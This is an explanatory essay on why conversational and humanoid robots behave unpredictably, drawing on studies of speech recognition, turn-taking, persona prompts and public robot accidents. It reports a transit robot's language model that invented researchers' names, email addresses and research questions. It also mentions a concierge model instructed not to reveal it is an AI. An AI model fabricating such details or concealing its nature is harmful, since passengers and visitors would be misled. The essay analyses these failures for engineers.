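Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared how models perform on tasks such as writing code and solving mathematics problems when they receive the task all at once or in pieces over several turns. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the task came in pieces. The best results fell only a little, but results varied much more between repeated attempts at the same task. The models often made assumptions in early turns and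 relied on them afterwards.

The 39% figure doesn't apply directly to a museum robot, because small talk rarely has one right answer and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But visitors do give information a piece at a time. For example, a visitor might ask the way to the clocks, get directions to the stairs, and only then mention a wheelchair, so the robot has to correct its earlier answer.

### The transit robot's invented researchers

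*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) collects short first-hand accounts of failures that researchers usually leave out of their papers. One comes from a team building a robot for public transport. A hidden operator controlled the robot and typed its answers, but replying to every unexpected question took too long, so the team tried a language model and gave it a prompt with the background of its role.

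In early tests, when the developers asked the robot why it was in the vehicle, it consistently made up details of the experiment. When they asked who the researchers were, it gave names and email addresses of people who did not exist, with affiliations that a passenger would have found plausible. It also volunteered research questions that were not in its prompt.

The team had expected small talk or harmless filler. They told the model in the prompt not to make up details about the experiment, but did not find this workable, because they had brought the model in to handle questions they could not anticipate and expected to have to keep adding instructions as new problems appeared. In the end the operator went back to typing these answers by hand, with long delays. This happened in testing among developers, so no passenger received a false address. The team does not report how often the model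 made up details.

The softmax formula helps to explain why a model makes up an address when it doesn't have one. The probabilities always add up to 1, so some token always comes next, even if the prompt lacks the information. The robot says "I don't know" or something similar only if the tokens of that reply score higher than the beginning of a plausible name. A robot using ChatScript, by contrast, can give only an address that somebody wrote down or that the script takes from elsewhere.

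An instruction in the prompt also works differently from a condition in a script. A ChatScript rule that excludes the word "not" never fires on a sentence containing it, whereas an instruction to a language model only changes the scores of possible next tokens. Suppose a robot begins an invented name in 30% of its replies to some question, and a new instruction lowers the scores of the tokens involved by 2 points at temperature 1. The chance falls to about 5.5%, so if 100 passengers a day ask that question, five or six of them will still hear an invented name.

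Another account in the same collection is about the length of replies. In a rest home, an elderly person spent about 30 seconds telling a listening robot about a holiday. The robot answered for about 10 seconds, ending with a question about cultural landmarks. The person said "Huh?" and changed the subject. Axelsson and colleagues note that a different prompt could reduce the problem but would not guarantee simpler questions. Builders can also filter the model's text before the robot speaks or use prewritten answers for certain questions.

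### Writing a persona into the prompt

Sophia's writers created its character by writing its lines. With a language model, builders describe the character in the prompt and the model produces the lines. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) selected ten recent studies of robots with language models and sorted the contents of the prompts into eight parts, which they recommend as a template.

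| Part of the prompt | What it covers | Studies out of ten that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | the robot's character and social role | 9 |
| Capability boundary | what the robot can sense, remember, reach and look up | 0 |
| Transparency | whether and how it tells people that it is artificial, and what its limits are | 0 |
| Task | what the conversation is for | 6 |
| Expectation and failure protocol | what to do when it is unsure or a conversation breaks down | 5 |
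| Privacy | what it may collect, store and use | 2 |
| User adaptation | how to speak to, for example, children | 3 |
| Ethical red lines | replies it must never give | 3 |

Ten hand-picked studies cannot represent the whole field, and Ashok and colleagues don't claim that they do, but the two zeros are still informative. If a prompt includes "You are a cheerful museum guide" but does not mention that the robot has no arms, the model may offer to carry someone's bag. In the transit robot's case, a capability boundary could have stated that the robot had no information about the researchers, and a failure protocol could have instructed it to refer such questions to a person. Either would have made the robot less likely to invent names, though it could still have done so.

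Ashok and colleagues also surveyed experts in human-robot interaction at a workshop in 2025. The 27 participants answered in three groups of 8 to 10, and each group filled in one questionnaire together. The survey therefore gives three sets of agreed answers, any of which may have been shaped by a single confident speaker. The groups agreed most strongly about the risks of false statements, manipulation and deception. They doubted that people can reliably recognise a robot's personality. One group wrote that "subtle cues are often missed", and another said that only extremes are clear.

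If visitors can't tell a slightly shy robot from a slightly bored one, they may report a personality change that the engineer can't find in the logs, or miss a real one. The participants also thought that a robot needs to remember earlier meetings to keep a stable identity, and that describing its character in the prompt is not enough.

As a proof of concept, Ashok and colleagues published two complete sample prompts, an online demonstration and its code. These show that someone can write a prompt with all eight parts and run a model with it. Despite the question in their title, the researchers did not measure any change of personality. They also did not compare robots with and without the template, so they have not shown that it keeps a robot's personality steady.

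An engineer could set up such a comparison fairly easily by putting the same hundred questions to one robot with each prompt, asking every question many times, and counting the false claims about the robot's abilities. Ashok and colleagues leave tests on different robots to future work and present the template as an aid to design and reporting. It is already useful for this, because another team cannot repeat an experiment without knowing the prompt. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots with language models and found the research largely exploratory, with widely differing set-ups and measures.

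### Narrow variation and repeatable surprises

A model that varies can still be predictable enough for its job. Suppose an engineer asks the museum robot 500 times when the building closes and gets 300 different sentences, all of which say six o'clock. The engineer can't realistically predict the exact sentence, but range prediction works well because the engineer knows what a visitor will learn. The Feynman answers first diverge in a similarly harmless way, since Queens is part of New York City. But there could still have been 80 different answers if half of them had said he was born in Paris, so an engineer has to compare what the answers claim as well as their wording.

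A range measured this way applies only to the model, prompt and questions tested. It is a poor guide to very rare answers, which take far more runs to estimate. Within those limits, a language model whose answers vary little may be easier to work with than a large script that no employee has read in full.

Repeatable output can still surprise engineers. If the transit robot had run at temperature zero on a fixed-order server, it would have given the same false email address every time, but the team would have been just as surprised the first time. Similarly, the product of two twenty-digit numbers never changes, but hardly anyone knows it before doing the multiplication. When a new visitor says a new sentence, the engineers have not yet run the model on it.

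Repeatability is most useful once something has gone wrong. If a server always gives the same answer to the same prompt, an engineer can use a saved prompt to reproduce the false address, then change one instruction at a time to see which change removes it. If a hosted model gives a bad answer once in 200 runs, an engineer who changes an instruction and sees 50 good answers may still not know whether the change did anything, because the original prompt would produce 50 good answers in a row about 78% of the time.

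## How hearing, seeing and moving add uncertainty

A server with fixed-order arithmetic gives the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt. But a robot in a busy room may never send the server the same prompt twice, even if every visitor asks the same question. The prompt contains a transcript of the question, and the transcript depends on the speaker's voice, the room and the microphone. Cameras and motors add more differences that an engineer cannot find by reading the program.

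### What a transcript leaves out

Sophia's dialogue system received each question from a remote speech recogniser as lowercase text without punctuation. Such a transcript can have every word right and still lose the speaker's meaning. "No, more questions, please" and "No more questions, please" both become "no more questions please". "You are tired?", spoken in a rising voice, becomes "you are tired", which looks like a statement.

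Audrey Brown, the character writer Riccio interviewed in 2018, said the recogniser was also biased towards American English. Even people in the UK sometimes faked American accents to get better responses. Brown couldn't change Google's recogniser, so she wrote Sophia as a character impatient for the rest of the world to catch up.

### Word error rate

Engineers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate. They compare the transcript with what the person actually said and count the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

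word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

The formula gives every mistake the same weight, whatever it does to the meaning, as these invented examples show.

| Spoken | Transcript | Mistakes | Word error rate | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why do you not like humans? | why do you like humans | 1 deletion | 17% | reversed |
| Why do you not like humans? | why do you not like human | 1 substitution | 17% | none |
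| Why do you not like humans? | why do you not like the humans | 1 insertion | 17% | almost none |
| Yes. | thank you for watching | 1 substitution, 3 insertions | 400% | lost |

The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser may produce more words than the person spoke.

A robot is more likely to mishear part of a long question than part of a short one. If each word independently had a 10% chance of being misheard, the robot would hear every word correctly in 53% of six-word questions but only 12% of twenty-word questions. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, because a cough or a slammed door spoils several neighbouring words. More questions are therefore heard correctly than this calculation suggests, but the others contain more mistakes.

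A robot also has to transcribe speech quickly. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) notes that streaming recognition, which produces text while the person is still talking, is usually less accurate than processing a finished recording. An error rate measured on finished recordings may therefore underestimate the errors in a live conversation.

### Noise, accents and children

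*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading speech recognisers on eight public collections of recordings to find out which would suit robots. Word error rates were about 6 to 10% for accented speech, 19 to 31% for noisy speech, and 48 to 148% for children and elderly people. Accents seem to be a smaller problem than they were for Brown, at least when people read prepared sentences aloud.

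The figure for noise is an average across two collections of recordings, on which the recognisers performed very differently. On Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, their error rates were 3 to 9%, though three of the four recognisers had trained on that collection. On the Pitt Corpus, in which people with dementia and a comparison group tell stories and do memory tasks, the rates were 33 to 58%. The average therefore partly reflects how the people in the Pitt Corpus talk, as well as the noise around them.

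Recordings of single words inflated the figure for age. In one collection of syllables and short words from children with a cleft lip and palate, the recognisers often produced text that the children had not said, which gave error rates of 170 to 668%. Sometimes they misidentified the language, most often as Arabic or Korean, and returned random characters. Robots often get one-word answers, such as "yes" or a child's age, so these failures matter more for robots than for software that transcribes lectures.

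*REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, measures the effect of noise more cleanly because the noise was added to clear recordings. The word error rate was 9.3% when the speech was 10 decibels louder than the noise, and 10.6% when it was only 5 decibels louder. The samples differed in size, so this small gap is approximate. About 93% of the mistakes were substitutions, where a wrong word replaces the right one. The transcript still looks complete, so the dialogue system may have no reason to ask the visitor to repeat the question.

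Results from an actual robot can be just as good. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, tested the hearing of Teleco, a small robot on wheels, before showing it at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. They counted wrong characters instead of words because written Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. With someone speaking about a metre away, the error rate was 6.7% in quiet and 7.2% with loud simulated noise, slightly better than the 7.9% from a hand-held microphone. These figures come from one person in a laboratory, although the team found similar performance for others.

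At the Expo, privacy rules kept the team from collecting data. They report that the robots recognised speech in most cases, despite reverberation, noise from other exhibits and sometimes heavy rain. But some visitors spoke too quietly for the microphones. Others turned to talk to a second Teleco whose microphones were not in use, so the system failed to process their words properly, the second robot stayed silent and the conversation stalled. Engineers could not have predicted this from an error rate measured on someone facing the microphone.

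A speech recogniser's error rate in one setting can be a poor guide to its error rate in another. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on two collections of Dutch children's speech. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 5.5% on one collection and 70.4% on the other, which was much noisier. An engineer who had seen only the lower figure would expect a robot in a school to work well.

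Speech recognition also tends to make more errors with younger children than with older ones. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites results for audio from head-mounted cameras worn by children in American homes. Word error rates were 30 to 37% for adults and 21 to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) likewise found high error rates for younger children and for single-word utterances.

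### Names, greetings and Sophia's answer about love

A speech recogniser can handle ordinary sentences and still fail on names. Axelsson and colleagues include an account by a researcher who was preparing a robot to interview patients, for a demonstration at the opening of a laboratory. The code was finished, and the researcher had tested parts of it with generic answers. In the final tests, the robot introduced itself and asked for the user's name. When the researcher and several international colleagues gave their names, the robot either mistook them for other words or asked for a repetition. Trying various pronunciations did not help. Everyone laughed at first, but they became frustrated when they realised that they could not use their real names at all.

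The team could have found this fault before the final tests by trying more varied names. In a real interview, the error could annoy people, and a patient's answers might be stored under the wrong name. A robot with a screen could avoid the recogniser by letting people type their names.

Before a panel discussion, another researcher in the collection met a technology museum's robot that used a language model to talk. The researcher greeted it in a noisy room and asked what it could do, expecting it to stay silent or ask to hear the question again. The robot answered, "I love you, too." Its programmer was standing beside the researcher, who later reflected that the same remark could have counted as harassment if the programmer had made it.

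The word "too" suggests that the transcript contained something like "I love you", though the account doesn't include the transcript. If so, the language model replied naturally to the wrong text. Some recognisers produce text even when nobody has spoken. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* reports that Whisper, which Pekarek Rosin and colleagues also tested, tends to output words for stretches of audio that contain no voice. A language model that receives only the text can't detect that it came from noise. Engineers can reduce the risk by first checking whether the sound contains a voice, and by having the robot ask the speaker to repeat what they said when the recogniser reports low confidence.

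At the 2019 Web Summit, the robot Sophia answered a question about love by saying that it didn't do sexual activities. That answer may also have begun with a hearing error. Hanson Robotics told Robitzki that the chat system had picked the line "based on the few words she was able to understand".

That explanation doesn't show which component failed. The recogniser may have returned only part of the question, in which case a better microphone could help. Or it may have returned the whole question, and the search may have matched only a few keywords. A new rule for questions about love could help with that. The company mentioned only the chat history, but an engineer would also need the original sound to tell which failure occurred.

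Input's *Hanson Robotics' Sophia robot doesn't want to have sex with you* (2019) joked that Sophia wanted the world to know this. According to Hanson Robotics, there was no serious reasoning behind Sophia's answer.

### How a robot decides that a speaker has finished

People pause in the middle of sentences, so a robot needs to tell a pause from an ending. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed period of silence, such as half a second or a second. Suppose a visitor asks the museum robot, "How do I get to the clocks," pauses for 0.7 seconds, and adds, "without using the stairs?" With a half-second limit, the robot starts giving directions to the stairs. With a one-second limit, it hears the whole question, but every reply starts at least a second late.

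The robot can also rely on the speech recogniser to tell when someone has finished talking. Google's service marks its text as interim while the person is talking and as final when it detects that they have stopped. This signal has to travel over the internet, so a slow connection delays the reply. The German broadcaster DW reported that the organisers of a 2023 press conference in Geneva with nine humanoid robots, including Sophia, blamed the internet connection for lags in the robots' answers.

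A newer method predicts the ending before it happens. Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, used a learned component called voice activity projection, which works directly from the sound and doesn't need a transcript. It predicts who will be speaking over the next two seconds:

1. It divides the two seconds into four stretches.
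2. For each stretch, there are two yes/no questions: will the visitor be speaking, and will the robot? That makes eight questions and 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns.
3. The network assigns a probability to every pattern, using the last five seconds of sound, and repeats this ten times a second.
4. The robot's software adds up the probabilities that concern the next 0.6 seconds to judge whether the visitor is about to stop.

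In February 2025 the team tested this in a shopping mall in Osaka with Sota, a 30-centimetre-tall robot that gave directions. On one day the robot relied on Google's signal alone, and its average delay was 2.14 seconds. On another day it used the prediction whenever it could and Google's signal otherwise, and the average fell to 1.15 seconds. The robot used the prediction for 51% of the turns that day, and its average delay on those turns was 0.71 seconds. The same visitor could therefore get a quick reply to one question and a slow reply to the next, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the questions.

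Visitors also answered the faster robot a little sooner, after 2.35 seconds on average instead of 2.61. They rated its conversation as smoother, at 6.13 on a seven-point scale instead of 4.67. Only 15 people rated each version, and the two versions ran on different days, so differences between the visitors may explain part of the gap. The team found no significant change in how often people rephrased a question or talked over the robot.

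Sota's microphone was off whenever the robot spoke, so that it wouldn't pick up the robot's own voice. If a robot like this starts answering too early in the museum example, it misses the words "without using the stairs". A person standing nearby hears them, but they aren't in the transcript, so an engineer who reads the log afterwards sees what looks like a complete question and a correct answer.

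### Filling the silence

A visitor who asks a question and hears nothing for two seconds may get impatient and repeat it or ask another, so that the robot's reply comes at the wrong moment. One remedy is for the robot to say something short while the language model prepares the answer.

*Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026) compared two ways of doing this in a Japanese mall in January 2026. In one condition, the robot used a fixed filler such as "I see", and in the other, a language model wrote a phrase to suit what the visitor seemed to be asking. If someone says "McDonald's would be nice", for example, the destination is clear after the first word, so the robot can prepare "The burger shop..." before the sentence ends.

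| What the robot said first | Average delay before it spoke | Average pause before the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.45 s | none |
| fixed filler | 0.94 s | 0.74 s |
| phrase written for the question | 1.15 s | 0.43 s |

Visitors waited somewhat longer than the table shows, because the measurements leave out the time before the recogniser's text appeared.

In 58% of cases, the robot began preparing the phrase before the visitor had finished speaking. This saved time, but the model had to work from an incomplete sentence. Okafuji and colleagues limited the phrases to ten Japanese characters and excluded factual statements and suggestions, but they still judged 20 of the 251 phrases to be breakdowns. Ten were cut-off fragments, and eight were vague questions. One visitor asked, "Where is UNIQLO?" and the robot responded, "Are you looking for something?"

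A fixed filler is easier to predict, since an engineer knows it word for word, but repeating "I see" soon sounds unnatural. Okafuji and colleagues collected 30 questionnaires for each condition and found no significant differences in visitors' ratings of the methods, but they warn that this doesn't prove the methods equally good.

### What cameras get wrong

Vision can affect what a robot hears. The Teleco robot that Lala and colleagues tested had a ring of microphones on its head, and software selected whether to listen straight ahead, 45 degrees to either side, or directly behind. Each direction covered a sector 60 degrees wide and two metres deep. A camera tracked the visitor, and the software listened in whichever sector the visitor stood in. If it found nobody in any sector, it did not listen.

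So a mistake in vision could make the robot ignore someone who was speaking clearly. Those settings, which the operators could adjust, also left a gap on each side between 75 and 150 degrees from straight ahead, so a person standing directly beside the robot would have been in no sector until it turned. During development, Lala and colleagues also found that the ready-made vision model often classified the Teleco robots as people, and they had to train it further on their own images.

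A robot that recognises faces can also mistake strangers for people it knows. Sophia's software compared each new face with about 30 stored ones. If each comparison had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, the robot would misidentify about 3% of strangers. If a thousand strangers walked past in a day, it would greet about 30 of them by somebody else's name.

Facial expressions are harder still, because a robot can recognise a frown correctly without identifying its cause. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examines whether robots could use people's words, faces and gestures to notice their own errors. Such signals had reliably indicated errors in laboratories, with one person at a time. During a three-week trial of a non-social robot in a public place, people still reacted to its errors, but those in groups also produced more signals unrelated to the errors. If a mother frowns because her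 son is pulling at her sleeve, a robot that interprets frowns as complaints may apologise for a correct answer.

### Heat and gestures

A robot's behaviour can depend on its temperature, which isn't in the script. Riccio describes small fans that blow hot air out through holes in Sophia's transparent skull, and more fans elsewhere in the body. The team wrote and rehearsed Sophia's conference speeches with energy use in mind. A wig or clothing holds in heat, so the same speech could run to the end in one costume and cause a protective shutdown in another. Engineers can foresee a shutdown by monitoring the temperature, but not from the text of the speech.

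A robot's cooling fans can also interfere with its hearing. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, cites the small humanoid NAO as a design failure because its microphones are close to its fans. A robot may therefore recognise less speech when it is hot and its fans are running than it did when it was tested cold.

Even a gesture that engineers know in every detail can have an unexpected result. One researcher who contributed to Axelsson and colleagues' paper was using an information robot in a conference foyer. When the researcher asked about the conference, the robot began to answer aloud and showed a list of options on its screen. As the researcher leaned in to scroll through the list, the robot gestured and its arm hit them. It did not hurt, but the robot kept talking as if nothing had happened.

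The robot was designed for users to press buttons on its screen, which brought them within reach of its arms, and it moved those arms whenever it talked. Each feature is reasonable on its own. An engineer could have plotted the path of the robot's hand to the millimetre and still not known that somebody's arm would be in the way. The robot could avoid such accidents by keeping its arms still while someone is using the screen.

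### Learned movement controllers

Walking robots are harder to predict than robots that talk from a fixed base, because they have to keep their balance. Engineers once programmed each movement by hand, using equations for a simplified model of the body. Now many of them train a neural network to control the whole body at once, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains. The training takes place in a computer simulation and works roughly like this:

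1. The network receives readings from the simulated robot, such as the angles of its joints and the tilt of its body.
2. It sends a command to each simulated motor.
3. The simulator calculates how the body moves, and a scoring rule rewards good results, such as staying upright.
4. The training program adjusts the network so that commands with good results become more likely.

After many repetitions, engineers copy the network to the real robot. The finished network, which they call a policy, turns sensor readings into movements. *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, by the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, reports that this approach takes far less expertise and effort than the older methods. It adds that most such work focuses on energetic movements like dancing, and that the resulting controllers are not precise enough for handling objects.

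A policy is trained only in the conditions that its trainers simulated. Suppose that every simulated robot had its feet on the floor, and two stagehands then lift the real one over a cable while the policy is still running. The legs now have no floor to push against, so the body doesn't respond as it did in training. The network still sends a command to every motor, just as a language model still outputs a token when it lacks the information to answer. The commands may be harmless, or they may make the robot kick hard. The scoring rule never covered this situation, so engineers can't use good training results to predict what will happen.

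Engineers widen the training conditions to reduce this risk. Popular Science's *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet* describes how the company Figure put its simulated robots on different kinds of ground and had them cope with trips and shoves. This prepares a robot for the disturbances its engineers thought of, and probably for similar ones. However, a shove is much easier to simulate than everything a crowd might do.

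### Two accidents in front of an audience

On 9 February 2025, at a Spring Festival event in Tianjin, China, a visitor reached out a hand to an H1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree. The robot staggered towards the visitor and thrust its head forward, and staff held it back. Asia Business Daily's *When Reaching Out to the Robot, It Suddenly Snaps Its Head Forward* reports that the manufacturer called this an accident caused by "program settings or sensor errors".

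The company's very short explanation covers two different faults. A wrong setting would probably cause the same trouble again in the same situation, and engineers could look for it in the configuration. A sensor error might last a fraction of a second and leave no trace unless the robot had recorded its readings. The explanation also doesn't establish whether a learned controller was at fault.

OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a summary labelled as AI-generated, describes the event as an attack. But a robot that loses its balance forwards has to step forwards to avoid falling, and to someone standing in front of a machine 1.8 metres tall, this could look like a deliberate charge. This explanation would fit the report that the H1 staggered, though Unitree did not give it as the cause.

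Less than two weeks earlier, 16 robots of the same model had danced on Chinese national television, reportedly after three months of training. They moved in time with human dancers and threw and caught handkerchiefs. Their engineers knew the music, the steps and the dancers' positions in advance, whereas in Tianjin a visitor could hold out a hand at any moment.

The second accident happened in Moscow in November 2025, at the first public showing of a Russian humanoid called AIdol. The robot walked on stage, tried to wave, lost its balance and fell over. Vladimir Vitukhin, who founded the company behind it, blamed the dark hall, saying that the robot's stereo cameras are sensitive to lighting (Meduza, *Russia's AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance*, 2025).

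Stereo cameras judge distance by finding the same point in two slightly different pictures, which is harder when the pictures are dark. The explanation is plausible, but Vitukhin had an interest in blaming the hall, and he was less definite when he spoke to the news outlet RBK. Euronews' *Russia's first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025) reports that he told RBK that the cause could have been poor lighting or a malfunction, and that the company had tested the robot under various conditions. According to Meduza, the head of a Russian technology association had already warned that the developers had invested little in the robot's ability to walk.

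If the lighting caused the fall, the engineers could have found the problem by switching off some lamps during a rehearsal. If instead the robot walked badly, waving may have been enough to topple it, since raising an arm shifts a robot's weight. Recordings from the cameras and balance sensors could help tell these causes apart, but neither news report mentions any.

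## How scripted and learned parts interact during a conversation

Better recordings might have shown which part of the robot failed in Tianjin or Moscow, but sometimes engineers have all the information they need and find that no part failed. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes an office robot called Alice, which invited a man to play a game while he was looking at his phone. When he said "Maybe later," Alice seemed to sulk. It turned its shoulder to him, stopped, said "No worries, it's all good," paused again and drove away.

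In an earlier version, a configuration file made the robot speak first and then turn. The team then used a language model to make the replies more natural, but the model took longer to produce them. To avoid an awkward wait, the team let the robot turn while it prepared its reply, and it finished turning before the reply was ready. The reply and the movement were both suitable, but nothing controlled their order any more.

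Engineers can combine a script with a learned model in several ways, and many robots use more than one. Each way has its own typical mismatches between the script and the model.

### A router that chooses between script and model

A router decides which component answers each turn. In the museum, it could read each transcript and send questions about directions to the script and everything else to a language model.

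This works only if the transcript is correct and each part has a record of the other's turns in the conversation. Suppose the robot asks a visitor a scripted question, "Have you been here before?", and she answers, "Yes, as a child." Her answer doesn't mention directions, so the router sends it to the model. If the model's prompt includes only the turns the model handled, it contains her answer without the question, and the robot may ask her what she means. The script's follow-up rule for "yes" also expires while the robot is speaking the model's reply.

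A router can also decide which facts a model receives. *NarraGuide* (2025) describes a mobile robot that people steer through a museum and talk to from a web browser. The system sorts what they say into intents, such as a question about the museum, a comment or free chat. A separate handler for each intent gives the language model different background information. If a router like this mistakes a question about an exhibit for free chat, the model may answer without the museum's facts but just as fluently, so nobody notices the mistake.

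### A script with gaps for the model to fill

Here the script fixes the order of events and the model supplies some of the words. The museum script might contain the line "The clocks are up the stairs" and a gap for one friendly sentence about clocks. To fill the gap, the script sends the model a description of what should go there, and the model returns a sentence.

The script's writer relies on the model's sentence to arrive in time and to fit the scripted words around it. The model can make it fit only if those words are in its prompt. Otherwise it might write, "You'll find them right behind me," just after the script has sent the visitor upstairs.

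Alice's reply was consistent with the rest of the script but came too late. A stored sentence is available immediately, so the writers of a purely scripted robot may never have to decide how long to delay a movement until the speech is ready. Khalastchi recommends fixing the order of speech and movement only where it affects the meaning, because delaying every movement would also look awkward.

### A model that picks from scripted actions

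The roles can also be reversed, with people listing the permitted actions and a model choosing among them. Alice originally understood requests that fitted a template, such as "where is" followed by a name. The team added a language model that could turn "Do you know Bob's whereabouts?" into "where is Bob". The rest of the software stayed the same, and the robot could decline a request that fitted no template. It stored each conversion for reuse to save time, so one wrong conversion could become a lasting error.

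A language model that chooses a robot's actions needs information about what the robot is doing as well as what the person has said. *Plan-and-Act using Large Language Models for Interactive Agreement* (2025) tests a model that chooses actions such as "speak" and "pause", with and without a line of text about the robot's current action, such as waiting for the person to make eye contact. Without that line, the model could not distinguish between the robot moving and standing still, and its choices were sometimes redundant or inconsistent. It also kept deferring to the person's current activity, so the robot never finished its task.

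MENTOR-1, a robot that gives tours of a robotics laboratory at Russia's Kurchatov Institute, uses a model to choose its gestures. Moskovskaya and Moscowsky (2026), in *Robot Guide with Multi-Agent Control and Automatic Scenario Generation with LLM*, describe the process:

1. A language model turns a long description of an exhibit into a talk for a particular audience, such as schoolchildren.
2. In a second step, the model inserts tags for gestures and facial expressions from a list.
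3. As the robot speaks, its control software starts each action when the speech reaches the tag.

A tag marks when an action starts but not when it ends. Two gestures may need the same arm at once, or an animation may need the head while the robot keeps eye contact with a listener. In the older version of MENTOR-1, people wrote the tags by hand. If new actions took priority, the movements weren't smooth, and if old ones did, the robot stood still for too long. The new control software gives each action a priority, then performs, delays, changes or cancels it.

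Moskovskaya and Moscowsky compared the new software with a simpler system in which a new action interrupted any other that used the same part of the body. The average number of interrupted actions per talk fell from 0.92 to 0.23, or from about 12 to 3 in total over the 13 talks compared. However, the new software avoids some interruptions by ignoring actions altogether, and the researchers don't report how many it ignores. The robot also performed about 25 actions per talk instead of 17, although roughly three quarters of the increase came from default behaviour such as returning to a neutral face. The researchers did not ask an audience which version it preferred.

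The control software checks for conflicts between parts of the body, but it doesn't check whether the face matches the words. In a humorous talk it wrote about MENTOR-1 itself, the model put the tag for an angry face just before the line "I promise to keep the rise of the machines to a minimum". That may have been a joke, but the software would have played the expression either way, because the tag was on the list and the face was free.

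### Written filters around a model

A filter inspects a request or a proposed response and lets it through, changes it or stops it. The robot Alice had a filter called the Decision Helper between incoming events and the code that responds to them. It could let an event proceed, adjust the response, send the event to different code or refuse it, and it gave a reason for its decision. One version checked whether requests were polite. After a polite request, the robot spoke faster and made livelier movements. After a rude one, it might back away, shake its body from side to side and ask the person to speak more politely.

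Someone who shouts "Get a doctor, now!" isn't being polite either. Khalastchi notes that this policy would be wrong in an emergency setting, where builders could instead install a helper that responds to urgency.

A filter can catch only problems that appear in what it checks. If a museum robot's filter blocks every sentence containing "kill", the robot can't say how many people the plague killed. The same filter lets through "Of course your brother can sit on the dinosaur" because the sentence contains no forbidden word.

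The model's record of the conversation must also show when the filter has blocked a reply. Otherwise, the model may later begin a sentence with "As I said" and refer to something the visitor never heard.

### An operator who selects or overrides

An operator can hear a question that the speech recogniser got wrong, see that a child is crying, and hold back a joke. According to Hanson Robotics, an operator and a manager usually travel with Sophia. The company doesn't explain whether the technician who moderates the robot's prepared speeches chooses lines, approves them or just starts them at the right moment.

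Sometimes the operator controls only part of what the robot says. In the system that Lala and colleagues built, the operator speaks through one Teleco robot while a second one stands beside it. The operator can press a button such as "Back me up", and a language model then writes a supporting remark for the second robot from a transcript of the whole conversation. The operator decides when the second robot speaks and what kind of remark it makes, but doesn't choose its words. If the speech recogniser has misheard the operator, the second robot could support something the operator didn't say.

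Operators make a robot's behaviour safer, but they also make it harder to tell whether the model or the operator is responsible for it. Suppose that 5% of a model's suggested replies are unsuitable and an operator stops nine out of ten of these. Visitors then hear an unsuitable reply once in 200 turns. Someone who judges the software by what visitors hear will think it is ten times as reliable as it is, and will discover the mistake when the robot runs without an operator. An operator can also press the wrong button, and people will blame the model.

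The voice doesn't help a listener tell what produced an answer. *AI or Human?* (2025) reports an experiment with IVO, a university's robot concierge, in which human operators and a language model took turns supplying the answers. Both sent text to the same synthetic voice and could trigger the same movements, and the model had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI.

A log that stores only the spoken sentences doesn't show whether the model wrote a sentence, the operator edited it, or the operator typed all of it. To tell where a reply came from, an engineer needs a record of the model's suggestion, the operator's decision and the time of each.

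Even the person talking to the robot may be following a script. For a graduation event at the Rhode Island School of Design, Riccio directed a rehearsal of a conversation between Sophia and the school's president, Rosanne Somerson. Both had scripted lines. An audience that didn't know this could easily have thought the robot understood Somerson's answers.

### One question at the museum

Suppose the museum robot has two arms and stands on a fixed base at the entrance. Its script contains directions to every exhibit, and a language model handles small talk. A girl asks, "Where are the clocks?" The robot should give the scripted answer, "Up the stairs, first door on the right," and point to the stairs as it speaks, but it does something else.

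| Component | Its specification | What it does | Specification met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | get no more than 10% of words wrong over a day | writes "where are the clogs" | yes, if the day's average stays below 10% |
| Router | send questions that name an exhibit to the script and all others to the model | finds no exhibit called "clogs" and chooses the model | yes |
| Language model | answer in one or two friendly sentences | writes "I'd be happy to show you the clogs. Follow me!" | yes |
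| Gesture selector | find a word for an emotion in the reply and choose the gesture listed for it | finds "happy" and chooses a cheer | yes |
| Motor controller | perform the gesture smoothly without hitting anyone | raises both arms | yes |

The robot cheers and stays where it is, while the girl waits for it to lead the way. The model's reply promises an action that isn't in the script and that the robot's body can't perform, and the gesture fits neither her question nor the promise. Yet the engineer responsible for each component could produce a test report showing that it works correctly.

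Adding "clogs" to the router's list as another word for clocks would fix only this question. The engineers could also add a capability boundary of the kind Ashok and colleagues recommend, and tell the model that the robot can't leave its base. This would make the promise less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

A stricter solution is to have the model name an action along with its words. "Escort the visitor" isn't on the robot's list, so the software could reject the whole reply before the girl hears it. But the model could still write "Follow me!" without naming an action, and the reply would pass this check.

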